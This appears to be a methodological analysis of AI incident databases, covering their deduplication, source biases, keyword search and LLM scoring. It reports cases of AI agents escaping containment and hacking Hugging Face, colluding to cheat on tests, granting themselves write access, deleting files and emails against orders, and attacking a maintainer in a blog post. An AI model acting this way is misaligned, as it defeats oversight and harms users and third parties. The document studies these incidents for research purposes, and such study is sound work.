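Many other entries are composites. One from August 31 combines a public warning by over 100 technology companies about cyberattacks with news that OpenAI agents had secretly cooperated to cheat on tests (OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026)). On December 5, AIM combined three stories with little in common except robots into a single hazard: Samsung's plan to show a humanoid robot at a trade fair, a Chinese proposal to regulate emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese company's work on military robots.

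The August 29 story also changed as different outlets reported it. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), from a Pakistani newspaper, credits the Observatory and says that Britain's AI Security Institute funds it and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it. The same paper's second article that day, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), adds that the Observatory had shared its findings with The Guardian. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026), a story from the Russian agency TASS, appeared a day later. It puts the count at over 330 and attributes the study to the AI Security Institute rather than the Observatory. A model that writes a summary from three articles could repeat either version. Its choice would depend on how highly the outlets rank, which doesn't indicate who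 had read the original findings.

On September 8, ten days after AIM's entry and well outside the four-day window, the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reported the same July count in *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). If Event Registry picks up a late article like this one and starts a new cluster, only the similarity check can stop AIM from recording a second "incident" based on the same statistic.

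### One break-in, at least twelve entries

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how often that check fails. By the end of July 2026, the OECD's monitor had at least seven entries about it:

- July 20: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, which names no developer
- July 21: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, after OpenAI came forward
- July 25: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
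- July 26: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*
- July 28: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
- July 28: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*
- July 31: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*

The four-day window can't be the only cause, because some of these entries are a day apart and two have the same date. The similarity check must also have failed to match them. Some of the splitting is understandable, since the July 28 stories included news about other companies' accounts. The July 26 entry is harder to justify, because it adds no new victim and its summary wrongly dates the break-in to July 22. The July 25 entry correctly dates it to July 11 to 13.

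By September 6, AIM had added at least five more entries that mention the break-in. One was based on new details about how the agents had communicated (OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026)). Another combined OpenAI's case with those of Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot (OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026)). Two entries logged responses to the break-in as separate incidents, one for OpenAI's two-week pause in development (OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026)) and one for an investigation by the state of Alabama (OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026)). The fifth covered both the break-in and the agents' takeover of a German wiki (OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate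 Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026)). The AI Incident Database, by contrast, keeps the whole affair as one record with 12 reports attached (*Incident 1604*).

The entries also classify the break-in inconsistently. Most label it an incident. The July 31 entry reports "unauthorized access and breaches" in its summary, but its explanation calls the event a hazard because no direct harm has occurred. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), from August 10, has the same contradiction. The models probably wrote the explanation and the summary from different articles. An analyst who downloads only incidents could therefore miss some coverage of real break-ins, but downloading everything returns the same break-in a dozen times.

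This affects a common use of such data. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in public incident databases as a lower bound, reasoning that true harm can't be smaller than the recorded harm. That holds if each event appears only once. But a raw count of AIM entries can be too high for a heavily covered event, even while the monitor misses thousands of events that nobody covered. Counts for famous cases will be the most inflated, because outlets return to them week after week.

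### More entries, but a smaller share of AI news

In February 2026 the OECD published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of AIM's data. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and follows each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes grew, some declined and others came and went.

The number of reported incidents is rising, but their share of all AI news is not. According to AIM's front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". At an AI conference in January 2026, the AIM team reported that the number of incidents was growing while their share stayed stable (OECD (2026)). The two accounts of the share may differ because they cover different periods.

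Both measures can be correct, because the share also depends on how much other AI news there is:

share = incident and hazard clusters / all AI clusters

At 1,000 AI clusters a day, AIM processes about 30,000 a month, and 300 entries are 1 percent of that. If AIM had 90 entries a month from 7,000 AI clusters in some earlier year, the share would have been 1.3 percent. The count would have more than tripled since then, but the share would have fallen because coverage of new models, data centres and share prices grew even faster.

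If Event Registry adds 10,000 outlets, both incidents and other AI news should increase, so the share will change less than the count. This makes the share a better guide to whether journalists are paying more attention to AI's harms relative to its other effects. It is still a poor guide to whether AI is becoming safer, because a stock market boom that doubled business news about AI would lower the share without reducing accidents. The number of articles about AI is also a poor substitute for a measure of exposure.

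Any comparison with the years before 2025 also has to allow for the change of pipeline in November 2024. The old classifier looked for sentences in which an AI incident linked two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, or Autopilot and a person it had injured. It could easily have missed a story about an unnamed victim of an unnamed system. The OECD has been reprocessing its older data with the new method to make the series consistent. Until that work is complete, part of any rise may come from the new method's greater sensitivity. The same problem will return when the OECD replaces GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026, because a newer model would probably classify stories better and shift the counts from the day of the switch.

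Of the 20 most recent entries on AIM's front page on December 5, 2026, 12 were hazards and 8 were incidents. Three of the hazards were warnings from prominent people: the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Another was Elon Musk's plan for Tesla cars to drive themselves worldwide by 2027. Six entries came from the same worry, that AI might break widely used encryption, and two of them were about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. It is debatable whether a speech qualifies as a hazard. AIM will show more hazards in a month when many famous people talk about AI risk, even if AI systems behave no differently.

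### What news outlets choose to cover

AIM can only be as balanced as the news it collects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measures which AI risks are covered by news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its data come from GDELT, not AIM's source, Event Registry, so the results describe news similar to AIM's input rather than AIM itself.

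The researchers searched for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 with 40 keywords. Most of the keywords came from New York Times articles about AI, and nine from articles in the AI Incident Database. The search returned 921,057 web addresses. Removing aggregators and press-release sites left 178,172, but the researchers could download only 31,252 articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, which left 12,385 from 105 outlets. The study therefore mostly describes free news, and nearly two thirds of the final articles are American. A monitor that needs the full text of articles has the same problem with subscriber-only stories, such as The Information's report on the Meta breach.

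GPT-4o also sorted the negative effects into seven risk categories, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' on a sample. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention a risk, and an article can mention several.

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
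| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Some of these differences may reflect how AI affects people in each country rather than editors' preferences, but the study can't separate the two. Either way, the mix of countries in the index affects the mix of risks in the monitor's output. If Event Registry added many South African outlets, AIM would probably collect more stories about jobs, inequality and the environment, even if nothing had changed in the world.

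Politics has a similar effect within one country. In the United States, 43.1 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use, compared with 36.2 percent in left-leaning outlets. For socioeconomic and environmental risks, the figures were 25.7 percent in right-leaning outlets and 36.7 percent in left-leaning ones. Both groups covered discrimination, but they often meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. A monitor that counts stories by category would count both kinds of story as discrimination.

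The least covered category, appearing in 9.3 percent of the articles, was human-computer interaction, which includes relying too heavily on AI and losing control over one's own decisions. Allaham and colleagues collected their sample before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, so the figure may well be higher now. But journalists covering gradual dependence on a chatbot rarely have a date, a victim and a document to quote, as they do with a lawsuit.

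## The AI Incident Database: volunteer submissions and editors' searches

The AI Incident Database also consists mostly of news reports, but people choose them, so its contents depend on what a fairly small group reads and searches for.

### From a seed list to submissions

The database launched in 2020. Its first large collection came from a research assistant, Sam Yoon, who started with links that Yampolskiy and Olsson had gathered. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon searched Google for keywords taken from those links and opened anything that looked relevant in the first three pages of results. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm.

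This was an open query, but its keywords came from well-known incidents, and such keywords tend to find similar incidents. A story that appeared only in a small local paper could easily rank below the third page of results. The methodology page accordingly describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

New material now comes from submissions. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866, according to Mengesha and colleagues, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but few were close to that average. In data from March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The top submitters were current or former editors.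 Anyone can submit reports, but a few people do much of the searching, and a change in what one editor reads can alter the totals for a whole country.

Most submissions come from contributors' casual reading, which works like an unwritten fixed source list, so outsiders can't check which outlets it covers. Some contributors also use keyword alerts and searches, or use LLMs and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. If the database has no incidents from a country, it may be because no contributor follows its news.

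The totals also depend on how much time the volunteers and editors have. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

### What editors count as one incident

Editors work from a written guide, which had its latest revision in October 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask five questions of each submission:

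- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause what happened?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously counts as an incident if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors normally exclude forecasts, benchmark failures and security demonstrations that hurt nobody, though they can file some of them separately as "issues". Many of the speeches and warnings that the OECD's monitor records as hazards would not qualify as incidents in the AI Incident Database.

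The guide also separates reports from incidents. A second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation normally goes into the incident's existing record, however late it appears. This rule has no four-day limit like the OECD's, which is largely why the database has one record of the Hugging Face break-in instead of a dozen.

Editors have to decide where one event ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or a separate one for every family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem, because journalists often describe them as a single long operation without giving details of each fake. The 2026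 guide allows separate records for a campaign and one of its component events if each record is useful on its own. This helps people find cases, but anyone who adds up the records may count the same harm twice.

Editors date each record by when the event happened, if they can establish it, so new entries keep adding to past years. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, only 56 have dates in those three months. Another 41 date from 2025 and 12 from earlier years, going back to 2020. The total for 2025 is therefore still growing, and counts for the most recent months are too low.

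### Fifteen incidents from Kosovo

Fifteen of those 148 incidents come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted Atherton to read the local coverage and then work backwards through earlier incidents that foreign media had barely noticed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The resulting records run from August 2025 to May 2026 and include TikTok videos made to look like television election news, fake interviews with voters, and an image of a party official meeting Serbia's president.

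Local journalists had already detected, attributed and reported these events, but the database did not include them until the search. A researcher who studies political deepfakes in small countries now has 15 cases that would have been hard to find in the international press.

The same search distorted several counts. Fourteen of the 15 Kosovo incidents are in the roundup's group of political and civic influence operations, which has 25 incidents and is the second largest of ten groups. Without those 14, the group would have 11 incidents and tie for sixth place.

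The search also affects the apparent growth of the database. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incidents, and the one for the following three months (Atherton, 2026) covers 108. The incident numbering implies about 109 for February to April 2026. The three-month total then rose by 39, to 148, and Kosovo accounts for 15 of the 39.

A database can become more complete and less representative at the same time. Suppose the local press in each of two countries reports 20 incidents, none of which are in the database. If an editor searches one country's press and adds the 15 incidents they find, the database covers more incidents, but all the new ones come from one country.

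| | Country A | Country B | Share of all 40 captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| After the search | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 38% |

Recall has improved a great deal, and no record is wrong. But a comparison of the two countries, which would have shown no difference before, now shows a large difference that doesn't exist. Searching equally hard for incidents in country B would fix this, but the database's editors have far too little time to do that for every country.

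Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and notes that the same batch also has clusters of incidents involving autonomous vehicles and chatbots. Someone who downloads the data without reading the blog could easily miss the warning. If the database had a field for how each incident was found (by chance, through a standing alert or in a deliberate search), analysts could keep the Kosovo cases for research and exclude them when measuring trends.

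### Ten times as many entries in the OECD's monitor

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's automated news monitor. The OECD total is about ten times as large, but because it includes hazards, the ratio doesn't establish that automated news monitoring finds ten times as many incidents.

Part of the difference comes from definitions. The OECD's total includes 5,312 hazards, which make up about two fifths of the gap. Without them, the OECD has 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the volunteers had. This comparison is still rough, because the AI Incident Database counts some near misses that the OECD would call hazards.

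Merging records explains another part of the difference. *Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study of corporate disclosures, combined the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor with the AIAAIC Repository, another hand-maintained catalogue of AI incidents. The study used an LLM to screen the OECD's entries for harm that had actually occurred and to group records of the same event. The two hand-maintained catalogues yielded 2,872 incidents, and the OECD's monitor added 6,129 that neither of them had. The monitor's front page showed about 17,629 entries at around that time. Its other entries were hazards, duplicates, stories that failed the screening or events that the other catalogues already covered.

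The 6,129 incidents may still include duplicates. The researchers told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident, and they mostly compared records dated within 45 days of each other. A lawsuit filed long after an accident could therefore be counted as a separate incident.

Sourcing explains much of the remaining difference between the two collections. The OECD's pipeline processes news every day, whether or not a volunteer is interested, so it finds many events that people miss. But its advantage varies a lot by subject. To study chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections, then separated individual cases from duplicates, composite stories and safety tests.

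| | Matching entries, 2024 | Individual cases, 2024 | Matching entries, 2025 | Individual cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 1 | 77 | 3 |

The OECD's monitor had 85 matching entries over the two years and the database had 14, but the database had twice as many individual cases. The numbers are small, and the two searches were not identical. For example, the database's six cases for 2025 could include suicidal thoughts without physical harm, while the OECD's three all involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. Still, the number of entries can't be treated as a measure of recall. Duplicates can also exaggerate a trend. The OECD's matching entries rose almost tenfold in a year, while its individual cases rose from one to three.

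Mengesha and colleagues think the two collections draw on largely overlapping sources, so an event that never reached the press will probably be missing from both. This matters to anyone using the overlap between the collections to estimate how many events both have missed.

### Why 600 labour incidents and 57 are not comparable

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports that the OECD's monitor has 600 incidents involving workers and the AI Incident Database has 57 labour-related incidents. The ratio is again about ten to one, but the two numbers measure different things.

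| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 600 | 57 |
| Where Ledford looked | US entries, January 2023 to August 2024 | All 721 incidents, any country or year |
| How Ledford selected them | The monitor's automatic "workers" label | Seven search terms, then reading the reports |
| Harm that might happen in future | 35 percent of the entries | Excluded |

Without the future threats, the OECD's figure falls to about 390. The "workers" label also covers people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure to deliver a system, while Ledford excluded the internal management of AI companies from the other list. The OECD's figure comes from a pipeline that the OECD replaced in November 2024, so the monitor might now give a quite different number for the same period.

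The lower figure depends just as much on method. Ledford's search terms retrieved 126 incidents from the database, and reading them ruled out more than half, leaving 57. "Scheduling" matched only six incidents, all of them about labour. "Hiring" matched 21 of the 57, along with 23 that were not about labour. The search could not find incidents whose reports contained none of the seven terms, so 57 is probably too low even as a count of the labour incidents already in the database.

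News coverage also affects the OECD's total. Ledford notes that its worker-related entries concentrate in arts and entertainment, and that the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed different industries were to AI. A policymaker who used the 600 entries to judge where AI harms workers would probably give too much attention to actors and too little to warehouse staff.

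### How the bias reaches later research

Even careful research often inherits the database's selection effects. *Whose Risks Count?*, which states its limitations explicitly, is a good example. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. The study tests whether companies involved in AI incidents had disclosed the relevant type of risk, either before the incident or in their next regular filing. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies had not disclosed it at either time.

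Those 1,901 incidents had passed through two kinds of selection. Journalists, contributors and the OECD's software first determined which events entered the researchers' initial set of 9,001. The researchers then dropped 6,771 because no company involved files with the US securities regulator, and another 329 because the necessary filings were missing. These exclusions reduced the share of incidents involving malicious use from 43 to 8 percent, often because nobody had named a company, and raised the share involving system failures and related safety problems from 13 to 30 percent. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 percent of the remaining incidents. OpenAI is absent because it doesn't file, although it is linked to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. Atherton's work on Kosovo probably made little difference to this study, because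 the anonymous maker of an election video doesn't file with the regulator.

The finding that half the incidents went undisclosed depends on this mix. Companies had failed to disclose the risk type for 33 percent of system failures, but for 98 percent of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news environment. The databases cover these diffuse harms least well. If they had contained twice as many, with the same lack of disclosure, the overall share would have risen only from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

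The contrast between 33 and 98 percent is even more robust, because it doesn't depend on how many incidents of each kind the databases contain. It could be wrong if the incidents that reach the press differ from others of their kind. They quite likely do, because press coverage attracts lawsuits and worries investors, which gives companies a reason to disclose. The researchers suggest that their results may understate how much companies leave out.

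The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an LLM to label each incident in the database by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used the tracker's output to report on trends. In a pilot test described in the update, two human experts independently labelled 10 incidents and then agreed on the correct labels. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched those labels at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but only after the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 10 incidents. The comparison was also undemanding on severity, where the experts' agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

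A larger test would give more confidence in the labels, but it couldn't show whether the trends are real. All 10 incidents in the test came from the database, so the test couldn't measure what the database missed. A perfect model would label the Kosovo videos as political manipulation, and the tracker's chart would show a rise in political manipulation. Readers may well trust that rise more because the labels had passed a test.

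*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further in separating risk from attention. Its model uses LLM-labelled incidents from the database and adjusts for the delay between an event and its report. It also uses Google search trends to detect bursts of public interest, and includes measures of exposure such as the miles autonomous cars have driven. These additions are sensible, but none of them would show an editor's decision to spend a few weeks on one country's newspapers.

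Combining sources helps less than it might seem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds company figures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned, to its incident index. Like the laboratories' incident disclosures, those figures rise when a company looks harder for problems. Jiao and colleagues drew their incidents involving children from three databases that all rely mainly on English-language reporting, and every case reached them through an adult third party, such as a journalist or a litigant. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, used English-language searches and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events outside English-speaking countries. Neither Jiao and colleagues nor the registry recorded each incident's country, so their data can't show how much of the world they miss.

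## The Loss of Control Observatory: keyword searches of posts on X

People who use AI systems often post about what went wrong before any journalist or volunteer editor hears of it. The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for these posts. *Scheming in the wild* describes its prototype, which covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. The OECD's monitor logged the Observatory's July 2026 count as a single incident.

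The observatory looks for scheming, which the paper defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which meets either half of that definition. A coding agent therefore qualifies if it openly deletes files against instructions, or if it claims to have saved files when it hasn't. News reports call all of this "loss of control", which makes much of it sound more dramatic than it was.

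### Why the observatory doesn't rely on news

The researchers object to news mainly because it favours dramatic stories. In one incident in the observatory's data, a Gemini agent edited a configuration file to give itself write access to a code repository. Nobody was hurt, and few newspapers would print it, but researchers on loss of control want to know about this sort of behaviour. Combining existing catalogues wouldn't help much, because they all depend on news reports, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* notes.

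They also object that news-based databases are slow. A report can take months to enter one, and even the EU's mandatory reports can take days. Someone deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system might need the information within hours or minutes. Posts on X can in principle supply it that quickly, but the prototype didn't test this. The paper analyses five months of posts in aggregate and reports no live alerts. The observatory's count for July 2026 reached the press on August 29.

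Some independent evidence suggests that agent incidents leave traces outside the news. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used AI agents to search for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Only 29 of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria were documented by news alone.

### What the query matches

The observatory's query has three conditions, and a post must meet all of them:

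AI term AND (scheming term OR reaction term) AND (image OR shared chat link)

| Condition | Examples | Irrelevant posts it lets in | Relevant posts it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI term | "Claude", "Copilot", "AI" | Posts about a mouse cursor or Meta's share price | Posts that name only an unlisted product, such as Kimi or Manus |
| Scheming or reaction term | "delete", "without permission", "omg", a skull emoji | Posts with everyday words such as "plan" and "problem" | Calm descriptions in words that aren't listed |
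| Image or chat link | A screenshot, a ChatGPT share link | Memes, adverts and charts | Accounts that consist only of text |

The scheming terms include over 1,000 keywords, mostly variations on 175 base terms. Some come from research papers, such as "gradient hacking" and "steganography", and others from annoyed users, such as "gaslight" and "bullshit". The published base terms don't include "wiped" or "overwrote", but a post that reads "Claude wiped my drive" could still match if its author added "omg", which is a reaction term. The reaction terms therefore partly make up for gaps in the scheming terms, though the search is more likely to miss an engineer's dry description of the same event than a post by someone who reacts strongly in public.

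Experiments have found that people are bad at thinking of all the relevant keywords, and even a list this long leaves some out. For example, the base terms are all in English. A Portuguese post could still match by naming ChatGPT and including a skull emoji and a screenshot, but few are likely to do so. Long lists also have side effects. "Agentic" is both an AI term and a scheming term, so an advert for an "agentic" product can meet the first two conditions with a single word.

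The image condition is meant to provide evidence. Screenshots can capture agents that work in a command line, and users often explain what they think happened. Shared links usually contain a longer conversation, and users can't doctor them as they can a screenshot. However, a link shows only that the conversation took place, not whether the user had set up the AI in advance to behave strangely.

A search of X can also find events that happened elsewhere. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of software, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The volunteer described the episode on his own blog, and the observatory found it because people discussed it on X.

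### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | Number left | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that match the query | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that pass pre-screening | 183,420 | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Credible reports, scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% (1 in 205) |
| Incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

The observatory collected about 4,860 posts for every incident it counted. This precision is very low, but the query can be broad because language models do nearly all the reading.

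In pre-screening, a cheap model rates each post and discards the clearly irrelevant ones. Its instructions are to aim for high recall and choose the higher rating when in doubt. That is sensible, but the paper reports no check of the 3.2 million posts the model discarded. If one in 10,000 of them was a credible report, the observatory lost about 320, compared with the 895 it kept.

Checking a sample of discarded posts can show that a filter missed many relevant ones. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million on Reddit. They then checked 50 kept posts and 50 discarded ones, and reported a precision of 70 percent and a recall of 97 percent. Those figures imply that 35 of the 50 kept posts were relevant, along with one of the 50 discarded posts. But the model discarded about nine times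 as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of all the discarded posts was relevant, the model missed roughly 100,000, and its recall was closer to 80 percent. This estimate depends on a single post, so a proper check would need a much larger sample. Even a larger sample would measure only the filter's performance, because Rowe and colleagues couldn't check posts they had never collected.

Deduplication removes far fewer posts than the other stages, but without it one story would have dominated the data. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, had deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's commands to stop. It accounts for 112 of the 895 credible reports, and the observatory counts it once. The procedure has three steps:

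1. Software groups posts whose summaries use similar words, which reduces the 895 reports to 809 groups.
2. It merges groups that mention the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", provided that their wording is at least slightly similar. This leaves 690.
3. A review of every group with three or more posts corrects the obvious mistakes. The paper calls this review manual, though its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

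The last step raised the total to 698. The review correctly split six posts about Claude deleting data into six incidents, because they described separate events. It also split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, which looks like a mistake. According to the paper, one of these posts is a later report of a database deletion that another had already described, one is a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several products. This adds at most three incidents to the total, so it hardly matters for the trend, but it means that an old event can be counted as a new incident when somebody posts about it again.

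### The scores, and the test on 52 posts

Claude Opus 4.6 scores each post that passes pre-screening from 0 to 9. The scale mainly measures how good the evidence is, though severity also matters at higher scores.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
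| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour is the more plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
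| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The total depends heavily on the cut-off at 5. Raising it to 6 would have removed nearly three quarters of the incidents, leaving 182 instead of 698. The model is instructed to choose the lower score when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which should keep some weak reports out. But a new model that scored borderline posts slightly higher could still raise the count a great deal.

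To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa of the models, at 0.77 against the experts' consensus.

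This is a decent result, but it doesn't show that the model is better than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is steadier than either expert's judgement and so easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, so it might score a little lower on new ones.

The test also provides little evidence of how many of the 895 credible reports are wrong. The researchers deliberately included examples of every behaviour they had identified, but only one in 205 of the posts that pass pre-screening reaches the cut-off. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.1 percent of the 183,420 posts, about 183 of the 895 reports would be mistakes. Scoring a random sample of the 895 by hand would give a much better estimate.

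The test also does not measure the recall of the search terms, because the researchers gave the models posts they already had. Kappa could be perfect even if the query missed most of the relevant posts on X.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The paper's best-known finding compares the first 32 days of the period with the last 32.

| | October 12 to November 12 | February 9 to March 12 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
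| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The bottom two rows are baselines. If incidents had risen only because people were complaining more about AI, or because X was returning more posts in general, the baselines should have risen about as fast. They didn't. Incidents still rose about 2.9-fold relative to the posts that passed pre-screening and 3.9-fold relative to negative posts about AI. (The paper's appendix gives the growth in negative posts as 1.39-fold, which would reduce 3.9 to 3.5.)

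Statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation too. The researchers also fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the whole period. Put simply:

log(expected incidents per day) = a + b × day + controls for the two baselines

Without the controls, b is 0.013, or growth of about 47 percent a month. With them, it falls to 0.008, or about 27 percent a month. So the growing volume of discussion may account for a fair part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

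The baselines can't separate more frequent misbehaviour from three other explanations.

Many of the incidents involve agents that write code or manage accounts, while both baselines cover talk about AI in general, including chatbots and image generators. The baselines could therefore miss growth in the use of agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and new coding models followed almost every month. If people were running three times as many agents by March, the whole 2.9-fold rise could have happened without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave. Adjusting for how much people use agents would correct for this, but most of the usage data belong to developers.

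Viral stories may change what people report. A developer who lost some files in October might have restored a backup without posting about it. After seeing the story about the deleted emails go viral, the same developer might well post a screenshot.

If users learned to include more of the transcript in their posts, the count would rise even if agents behaved exactly as before, because a claim with no evidence scores 2 while the same claim with a clear screenshot can score 5. The share of pre-screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which fits better evidence as well as it fits worse behaviour. The observatory could investigate this with its existing data, because the scoring model records what type of evidence each post contains.

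The researchers acknowledge all three possibilities and say their method can't reliably track how prone models are to scheming. The 4.9-fold figure is best read as growth in well-documented complaints.

### July 2026

The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time the press reported its July count of over 300, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one recent case, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, but a growing proportion fell into the more severe categories.

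July's count was almost twice June's, but its daily rate was about the same as the prototype's. The observatory found 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, or about 10 a day. June's rate must have been roughly half that, so the number fell before it rose again. Someone who saw only the August headlines could easily imagine a steady climb. This comparison assumes that the observatory kept the same search terms, scoring model and cut-off, since changing any of them could change the count.

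The jump from June to July has at least two plausible causes. One is the release of a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to several developers, it tended to delete their files without being told to. The other is publicity. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, and by August 6 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* was discussing a run of such cases. Users who had just read about rogue agents may have been quicker to see their own agent's mistake as another example. Daily counts would help distinguish these causes, since a rise that began before July 16 could hardly be a reaction to Hugging Face's announcement.

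### Who posts, and what they notice

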